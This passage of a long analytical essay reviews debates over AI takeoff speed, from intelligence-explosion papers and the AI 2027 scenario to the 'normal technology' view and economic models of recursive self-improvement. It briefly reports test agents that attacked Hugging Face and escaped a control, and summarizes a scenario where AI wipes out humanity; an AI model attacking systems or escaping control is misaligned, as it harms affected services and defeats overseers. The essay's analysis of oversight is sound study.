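Also in September, more than twenty researchers published a joint assessment, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Clark, and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. It concentrates on software because a company can start using a better program almost immediately, while better chips usually need years of construction and manufacturing.

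They write that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. They think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say only that preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an explosion, and their main text doesn't give a probability.

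On this view, takeoff begins with a larger research workforce. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level in research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's present computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. These AI researchers would make the next AI more efficient, so the same computers could then run even more of them.

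The main obstacle is that discoveries get harder to find. Economists use a number, *r*, to compare the growth in research effort with this growing difficulty. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

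The need to test ideas on computers could also easily limit progress. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if these experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Chan and colleagues also have no direct evidence on how much AI would be held back by slow processes, such as training runs, which can take three months or more.

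Proponents' best argument for a jarring transition is that faster research can make some dangers grow more quickly than the protection against them, even if AI helps both sides equally. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might help design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

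Chan and colleagues also fear that people would lose oversight as they do less of the research, and that a company or state with a large enough lead could escape the checks on its power. They recommend that governments:

- require companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated and how quickly their systems are improving;
- prepare ways to limit the pace, such as rules on how far capabilities may rise within a given period or procedures for pausing particular work in data centres;
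- plan for emergencies in advance, and build defences against the misuse of AI, including by governments themselves.

The paper proposes preparing to slow AI, but it does not call for stopping it now. It also warns that a badly designed mechanism for slowing AI could let a government slow every company except the one it favours.

### AI 2027 and the demand for a pause

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, published the most detailed account of a jarring transition in April 2025. In its scenario, *AI 2027*, AI learns to code without human help in 2027 and speeds up the research that produces its successors. Superintelligence follows later that year. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which the leading company slows down to regain control of its systems and one in which it keeps racing against a Chinese rival. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity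 ever builds’* describes the bad outcome, in which the most powerful AI has organised itself by 2030 around making the world safe for itself and wipes out humanity to make room for its infrastructure. Marcus called the story "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

The scenario shows how one plausible decision could lead to the next, but its detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. A story that needs five independent steps, each with an 80% chance, has about a 33% chance of coming true. It can still show readers where a company might have a last opportunity to slow down.

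The group's forecasts moved later after publication and then earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their biggest reason was an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Because they don't think companies are on course to align such a system, they want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

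Others share the worry but doubt the 2027 date. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi puts the chance of such an AI researcher that year a little below 50%. He thinks humanity could realistically pass "the full point of no return" in 2027, but probably won't. He wants plans that work whether AI advances this quickly or takes longer. He also reports that Christiano, who in 2018 expected a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could seize control within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

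Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build AI safely. His position is less open to a pause than Anthropic's June essay. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with measures to pace frontier development and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

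Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to lead a "race to the top" on safety, which pushes its rivals to race on both superintelligence and safety. That would be worthwhile only if the best safety efforts were good enough, and Zvi thinks they are woefully inadequate.

### The weakest step in the argument

These writers disagree about dates and remedies, but most argue that progress will speed up because AI is taking over the work of improving AI. They think faster progress will leave people fewer chances to learn from mistakes and that institutions can't speed up enough to compensate, so somebody has to slow AI down.

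The claim about mistakes holds up fairly well. A faster takeoff leaves people less time to deal with each mistake, though they may not see fewer mistakes. If companies build just as many generations of models on the way to superintelligence, each generation can still reveal its faults. A safety team that needs four months to understand a failure can finish before the next generation if a new one arrives every six months. If one arrives every two months, two more will have arrived by the time the team finishes, and both may have inherited the fault.

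The claim about institutions is true of elections and treaties but too strong as a general rule. AI could speed up safety research and help officials with their work. Governments can also pass rules in advance that take effect once a company crosses a stated limit, so they would not have to legislate during a crisis.

The weakest step is the first, from AI doing more of the research to progress that speeds up enormously and keeps speeding up. There is good evidence that AI does much of the work, and METR's estimate suggests that at least one company is moving faster as a result. But doubling the pace fits a year's progress into six months, which is far from fitting many years' progress into a few months. For anything close to an explosion, *r* has to stay above 1, and the time needed to run experiments can't slow progress too much. Chan and colleagues themselves call the evidence preliminary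 and sometimes mixed. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rely on a self-improvement loop, but they still assume that AI can replace researchers and that the results will reach the world quickly.

This weakness is a stronger objection to slowing AI than to reporting rules, which impose little burden and would produce the data needed to settle the question. A slowdown would do more harm, especially if Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, because some patients would die waiting. He accepts the delay because he thinks the danger is close and that progress would still seem fast. Someone who doubts the first step of the argument has good reason to support reporting rules now and ask for stronger evidence before supporting a slowdown.

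### Warnings from people who sell AI

Anthropic profits from the technology its leaders warn about. Nolan noted that it was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its June essay. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that the company had already confidentially submitted a draft of its listing papers.

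A sceptic can read the warnings as advertising, since saying a product might overturn civilisation can attract investors, or as a way to hold back competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies while Anthropic could afford to comply. Amodei's essay gives the second reading some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would especially appeal to a company in the lead.

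A more charitable reading is that people inside these companies see the evidence first, and that they would be unlikely to promote their own product by warning about it. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue and large parts of its lead for its mission. Zvi finds that the company sometimes does the right thing when it requires sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. The argument gets better support from people who have no AI company to promote. MacAskill and Moorhouse made much of it more than a year before Amodei's essay, and Lifland and colleagues want stronger measures to slow AI development than Amodei does.

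Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. In a newsletter post about the article, he observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay the share sale. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties.

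Karpf's criticism applies mainly to the remedy. Outsiders can check many of the claims about the danger if companies release the data, but a voluntary slowdown is harder to trust when the company that designed it can also decide when to relax it. Amodei's November proposal to put embedded evaluators into law would partly address this problem if the law gives someone outside the company the power to act on the evaluators' findings.

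## The view that no threshold has been crossed and change will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that breakthroughs inside a laboratory will soon change the world outside it. Amodei and Zvi both expect such rapid change, though they disagree about what to do. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic new policies or a technical breakthrough.

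They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they don't use the word to mean unimportant. They don't predict that AI will stop improving, either. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complained that readers had warmed to their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was a disappointment. They thought one product should not have changed anyone's mind, because they expect the effects to come slowly even if capabilities improve quickly.

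### From a model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it may require new laws or a new way of running a company. In slides that share the essay's title, Narayanan gives the example of a language model, a code editor that uses it, and people who make simple apps with the editor.

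Each stage has its own speed limit, so speeding up one may do little to shorten the whole process. Suppose developing a model takes two years, turning it into a dependable product takes three, and reorganising an industry around it takes ten. If AI cut the first stage to nothing, the total would fall only from 15 years to 13.

The limits are tightest where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old, largely because complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. For example, the software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with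 false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from flagging patients whom doctors were already treating.

Learning by trial and error is also slower in the world than in a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving yields better data, but the process took more than two decades because companies couldn't safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road to learn faster. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes driverless Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night, the kind of fault that engineers tend to find only after deployment.

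Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same in offices, where much of what people know is unwritten. AI would have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm. Even then, institutions may not change. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Factory owners took decades to profit from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories.

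*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, rejects both slow diffusion and strict speed limits. The evidence about old statistical methods is limited to systems that an institution buys and installs, whereas a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without waiting for hospital approval. A commenter on Second Thoughts adds that anecdotes about firms struggling with AI should count for little beside the AI companies' extraordinary revenue growth. Revenue shows that customers are paying, but not how many of them have reorganised their work, the stage Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest.

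### Test scores, reliability and power

GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. Narayanan and Kapoor think this reveals very little about whether it could do a lawyer's job. The exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and largely omits the judgement needed for a court filing. They think that, in general, the easier a task is to score automatically, the less it resembles professional work. They prefer experiments that give a tool to some professionals but not others and compare the results.

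Reliability matters too. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without an error only about 37% of the time. Narayanan argued in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that this kind of unreliability explains why AI research assistants were more useful than shopping agents, since a flawed report does less harm than a wrong purchase. In February 2026 he, Kapoor and others published a paper that proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

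The same arithmetic shows how usefulness could jump. If the success rate per step rose from 99% to 99.9%, the agent would finish about 90% of the time. A firm might then have good reason to adopt an agent it had rightly rejected a year earlier, even though the agent's score on a test of single steps had barely changed. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* makes another objection, that people can use AI where it is strongest, so its strengths may matter more than its failures at easy tasks.

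Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They grant Zvi's point that a human partner no longer adds anything in chess, but think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

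If this view is right, controlling AI is much easier. Companies could give each system only the access it needs, monitor it, and install automatic shut-offs, even if nobody had solved alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this supervision to become a growing share of human work.

### What they and the *AI 2027* authors agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo and two other authors of *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, had brought them together and wrote the first draft. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do just as well, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that:

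- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but strong AGI built and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all;
- AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029;
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and its spread through the economy is generally good;
- nobody has solved alignment, so current AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons;
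- developers should be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and governments need the expertise to follow what they are doing;
- a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

They still disagree about what lies beyond the next few years.

| Question | Authors of *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| How would strong AGI arise? | From current work, with a dramatic acceleration once AI fully automates AI research | Through feedback from use in the world, which limits the pace |
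| What do high benchmark scores mean? | Some are important evidence that AI research is close to automation | People will still outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| Would self-improvement cause an explosion? | They expect so | Limits outside the laboratory, such as a lack of real-world data, could prevent it |
| What keeps AI safe? | Alignment is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Alignment helps, but other controls can manage the effects of deployment |

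At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much like 2025, so an ordinary-looking economy before then is not evidence for either. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly argues that gradual early impacts would not show that the technology is like earlier ones.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

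Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would hold even if AI improved itself very quickly. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions whether AI will improve that quickly. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they far surpass people. He thinks such a striking claim needs very strong evidence, which its defenders haven't supplied.

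One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He draws on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Keeping progress steady required a rapidly growing number of researchers.

Bottlenecks, such as the wait for chips or experiments, can also hold back the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Thorstad also doubts that growth in hardware brings equal growth in intelligence. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds ten points on some scale of ability. If computing power doubles every year, it grows exponentially, but ability rises by only ten points a year. For ability to accelerate, the doublings would have to come faster and faster.

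These arguments shift the burden of proof, but they don't show that an explosion is impossible. If AI does the research, the number of researchers can grow along with the difficulty of the problems, and the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues cite already compare the two. The argument about hardware also depends on the scale used to measure progress. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 10 out of 11, so ten gains of 40 rating points turn an even match into a lopsided one. Steady gains on a scale of intelligence could likewise have very uneven effects.

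Thorstad's case is strongest against the claim that growth will approach infinity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* supports him, finding that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. But Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite, which could still be far too fast for a parliament to keep up with.

### Marcus, LeCun and a panel of forecasters

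Some sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). That month, Marcus still disputed that OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

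Both could be right even if change isn't slow. Even if language models can't reach human-level intelligence, they might run experiments and write code that help researchers find the design that replaces them. A system also doesn't need to be AGI to break into a hospital's computers. LeCun's claim counts most against forecasts that assume companies only need to make today's models bigger.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so they do not consider AGI more likely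 than not by that date.

The definition is also demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that outperformed nearly all AI researchers but was a mediocre negotiator would not qualify, though it could transform AI research. The 2050 median is therefore weak evidence of when a laboratory might automate its own work.

In a separate 2026 publication on the future of AI research, the institute found that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is another reason for caution, since experts who underestimate progress on benchmarks may also expect AGI too late. How much earlier to set their dates depends on how closely benchmarks track real work, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

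### Claims that 2026 has overtaken

The most sweeping denial of self-acceleration came just before the new year, when El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process Good's paper had described 60 years earlier. According to Axios, this was still true in August 2026 in the strict sense of sustained self-improvement without people. But El Louadi also saw no acceleration of any kind, a claim that was poorly supported even in 2025.

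His main chart shows AI improving along a smooth line with no upward bend. He labels the line "observed", but he calculated it from the growth in computing power, using a formula that predicts how much a model improves with more computing power. That method could not have detected AI speeding up its own development, because the line would look the same whether people or machines were finding better algorithms.

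El Louadi's other chart shows research spending rising while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so gains have to shrink near the top. Raising a score from 50% to 66% eliminates about a third of the errors, and so does raising it from 90% to 93.6%. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is direct evidence against the claim that nothing has sped up, although it covers only one company. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads the data differently in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) and finds OpenAI's results on real research tasks flat.

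Two predictions in the joint statement have also held up poorly, and the *AI 2027* team had agreed to both. One was that AI would be unable to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt ran to thousands of lines, that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, and that students often build simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied one. Yet they accepted that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

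The other prediction was that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds, the prediction was arguably wrong within a year. The signatories could reply that people chose the problem, or that mathematics isn't science, but either reply would make the prediction much narrower than it sounded.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is also somewhat in doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, because it concerned getting people to act against their own interests, and the 2025 essay had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. But someone who wants to swing an election doesn't need voters to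 act against their own interests, so the prediction is less reassuring when read this narrowly.

The claims about diffusion have held up better. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, even Thompson (2026), who thinks AI's dangers make it abnormal, accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow. Kapoor and Narayanan report that he cites average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. Only evidence from hospitals and firms, not better test scores, can refute a claim about them, and that evidence takes longer to arrive.

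### What would count against the view

This makes the view hard to test early. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it, and that if they are wrong they will probably be "wrong wholesale". However, they accept that strong AGI deployed within the decade would mean their framework had failed, and that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Applying that test would require specifying the tasks and how many failures to allow.

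Stronger evidence against this view would be AI that learned an unfamiliar job from a few examples, as a new employee does, without years of data from earlier deployments. That would weaken the reason for expecting each industry to go through its own slow cycle of deployment and data collection. It would also be strong evidence if hospitals, courts or insurers handed consequential decisions to AI within two or three years of it becoming capable of making them, with error rates no worse than before. A rise in the number of people who have tried a chatbot would be much weaker evidence.

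### Why slow diffusion would not slow a laboratory

An AI company is the first user of its own inventions. It can give a new model to its engineers the day training finishes, without a sales process or an outside regulator's approval. Its work is mostly code and experiments that computers can score, and a failed experiment usually wastes computing time rather than lives. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are therefore short or absent within the company. Hospitals could take 20 years to adopt a tool while the laboratory that made it developed dozens of newer generations.

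Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that AI does harm or good when people deploy it, so a stronger model inside a laboratory changes little by itself. But using a model internally is also deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, so the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting a product. OpenAI could still shut them down, which supports the view that people can control AI without perfect alignment. Their escape also shows that one of the ordinary controls failed at a leading company.

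Slow diffusion doesn't protect against criminals, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), because an attacker doesn't have to retrain staff or redesign an organisation. They also estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best, so restricting the leading models would delay attackers only briefly. They would rather strengthen society's defences, and cite automated tools that have long found software flaws at a scale no person could match. Those tools were free to everyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers.

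That precedent is encouraging for large software companies, which have security teams ready to use new tools. It is less encouraging for the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as under-defended. If these institutions take years to adopt new technology, they will be slow to adopt the defences too, while attackers can use a new model within days.

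## When AI research would start to accelerate itself

An AI company could automate most of its research without setting off an acceleration. Good ideas get harder to find, so AI research accelerates itself only if each improvement in AI speeds it up more than the growing difficulty slows it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a test that a company could apply to its own data. It calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. Fast progress alone doesn't show that an acceleration is self-sustaining, because companies have also been hiring people and buying chips.

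### From a research equation to a test

The derivation starts with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* stand for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company can reach the same ability with less computing power. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. Let *L* be the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation is:

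yearly improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If ideas get harder to find, β is positive. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

With a fixed staff, growth slows as *A* rises. If both exponents are 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate, and the company has to double its staff to restore it. In general, steady growth requires *L*^λ to rise as fast as *A*^β, so efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as the research staff. This ratio is the return to research, which Chan and colleagues call *r*. Economists can estimate it by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort.

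Now let AI do some of the research. Replace *L* with total research effort, which combines people, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. When efficiency rises by 1%, the next model becomes more capable, and a more capable model adds to research effort. The same 1% also makes the next discovery harder. Growth speeds up on its own only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty, which happens when:

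return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency makes models 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort. Effort then rises by 0.6%. Multiplying 0.6 by the return to research shows whether the gains fade or growth accelerates. They fade if the return is 1, which gives a product of 0.6, and growth accelerates if the return is 2, which gives 1.2.

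Good's argument of 1965 skips this comparison. Even full automation of research leads to an explosion only if the product exceeds 1.

### The test with numbers in it

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power had each been growing roughly threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Across past models, the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, so a threefold gain in efficiency corresponds to about seven ECI points.

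The product then reaches 1 if each ECI point raises research productivity by about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5). A year of threefold algorithmic progress adds seven points, which at that rate, continuously compounded, would triple research effort, the same growth that kept progress steady before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to reach that threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

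Nobody has measured how much AI has raised research productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies could not clearly detect any uplift. Spreading the fourfold gain over those points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% a point, and a loop strength of 0.56. At that rate, a seven-point gain would less than double research effort, which would have to triple for AI research to start accelerating itself.

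They conclude that AI is not in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger. The table shows how much this conclusion depends on the inputs. The first row follows their calculation, and the others apply the same formula to different inputs.

| Uplift over 16 ECI points | Algorithmic progress per year | Gain in effort per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
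| Fourfold | 3x | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold | 3x | 4% | 0.28 |
| Twelvefold | 3x | 16% | 1.0 |
| Fourfold | 10x | 9% | 1.2 |
| Fourfold, but only for human labour, counted as a third of effort | 3x | 3% | 0.19 |

The survey probably overstates the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only people's own tasks, while research depends on experiments too. According to one estimate they cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the uplift applies only to that third, total effort rises about 1.6-fold and the loop strength falls to 0.19.

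The rate of algorithmic progress is a more serious uncertainty. Published estimates range from 1.5x a year for small models to 10x for the whole development process, and about 7x would be enough to bring the fourfold case to 1. But 10x is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. At 6.5, it would add 15 ECI points a year by itself. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which would add another nine or ten. Together they would add 24 or 25 points a year, but Claude took more than a year to gain 16. Either training compute has recently grown much more slowly, which can't be ruled out because data since 2024 are scarce, or the 10x and the 6.5 shouldn't be used in the same calculation.

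Averaging over 16 points also hides recent change. Suppose the uplift rose slowly to twofold over the first 12 points, then doubled over the last four. Each of those last four points would have added 17%, and the loop strength at the end would be 1.1, though the average would still be 0.56. Repeating the survey with every new model could reveal such a rise.

Spending data offer a check that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Older studies imply that one ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of an AI. How much that adds to total effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even at the higher figure, that share would have to be about half for one point to add 15% to total effort, and at the lower figure no share would be enough. Companies don't publish this share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that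 the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less.

Chan and colleagues also judged that AI had not reached the threshold, but they cited a July version of this same work, so their judgement adds little independent support. They cite other researchers' estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which are higher than the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use. With the fourfold uplift, those estimates give loop strengths between 0.7 and 1.1. But Chan and colleagues focused mainly on what happens after full automation, when each doubling of efficiency could let the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest version of that case, the two responses multiply to 1, so only *r* determines the loop strength.

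A loop weaker than 1 can still greatly speed up progress. In the equations above, if outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength *s* eventually multiplies the growth rate of efficiency by 1/(1−*s*). That factor is a little over 2 when *s* is 0.56, and 10 when it is 0.9. METR's estimate that Anthropic has been progressing at about twice its historical rate is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. Below the threshold, though, the faster growth fades if companies stop adding people and chips.

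### Why faster than exponential need not mean infinite

In the equations economists usually use, growth that stays faster than exponential reaches infinity on some date. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real development goes in rounds, since an AI has to finish helping with its successor before the successor can start work. If the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, never falls below a week, at most about 52 rounds fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are.

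Reaching infinity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero. Ord takes an example from a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose AI does the research that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that half a year. The total stays under four years, however many doublings follow.

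The rounds also have to shorten fast enough. If they take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit, so no singularity occurs. The gain in ability per round doesn't have to grow. With Solomonoff's timing, an AI that added one point of ability each round would still pass every finite level within four years.

Ord doubts that generation times can get anywhere near zero. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but those gains soon run out. Better ways of training a model take months to pay off, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. He considers it quite plausible that an intelligence explosion would go through four phases, which he numbers from zero:

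0. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially.
1. AI takes over more of the work and the rounds get shorter, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
3. AI approaches some limit, and progress levels off.

Suppose each round makes AI 50% better. With one round a year, AI would be 1.5 times as good after a year. With three-month rounds it would be about 5 times as good, and with one-month rounds about 130 times. The pace of improvement therefore depends heavily on the minimum length of a round, though improvement stays finite in all of these cases.

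For the same reason, a finding that growth is finite is not very reassuring. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress, along with many of the dangers of an explosion. A loop strength of 0.9 could eventually produce that tenfold speedup without ever passing Cunningham and colleagues' test.

Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how the trend continues. For example, if AI improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, ability stays finite at every date, even though the first months look like the start of a singularity. A slow start doesn't rule out a singularity either, because later growth can make up for it. Ord accepts a loop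 strength above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against, but he would also look at how the strength is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments require leading companies to report those times.

The choice of measure can mislead too. If an AI's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%, the average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000. At perfect accuracy that number becomes infinite, even though the AI has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, could in principle also become infinite while an AI still learned slowly or lacked creativity.

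### A loop with a delay

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev (2026) includes the waiting time in a test much like Cunningham and colleagues'. He derives a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease, that measures whether a small gain in AI's research ability leads to a larger or smaller gain after one development cycle.

He calculates the reproduction number by multiplying how much an improvement could raise later research productivity by the fraction of that benefit that survives checking, training and deployment, then dividing by how quickly research gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 12% more productive, but half the benefit is lost because people can't review the AI's work quickly enough. If research has meanwhile become 5% harder, the reproduction number is 6/5, or 1.2, and small gains grow from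 cycle to cycle.

Burtsev finds that the length of the cycle limits how fast extra gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, they grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, however much money the company spends. Halving the cycle raises the limit to about 107% a year. Chan and colleagues note that companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how far that can go.

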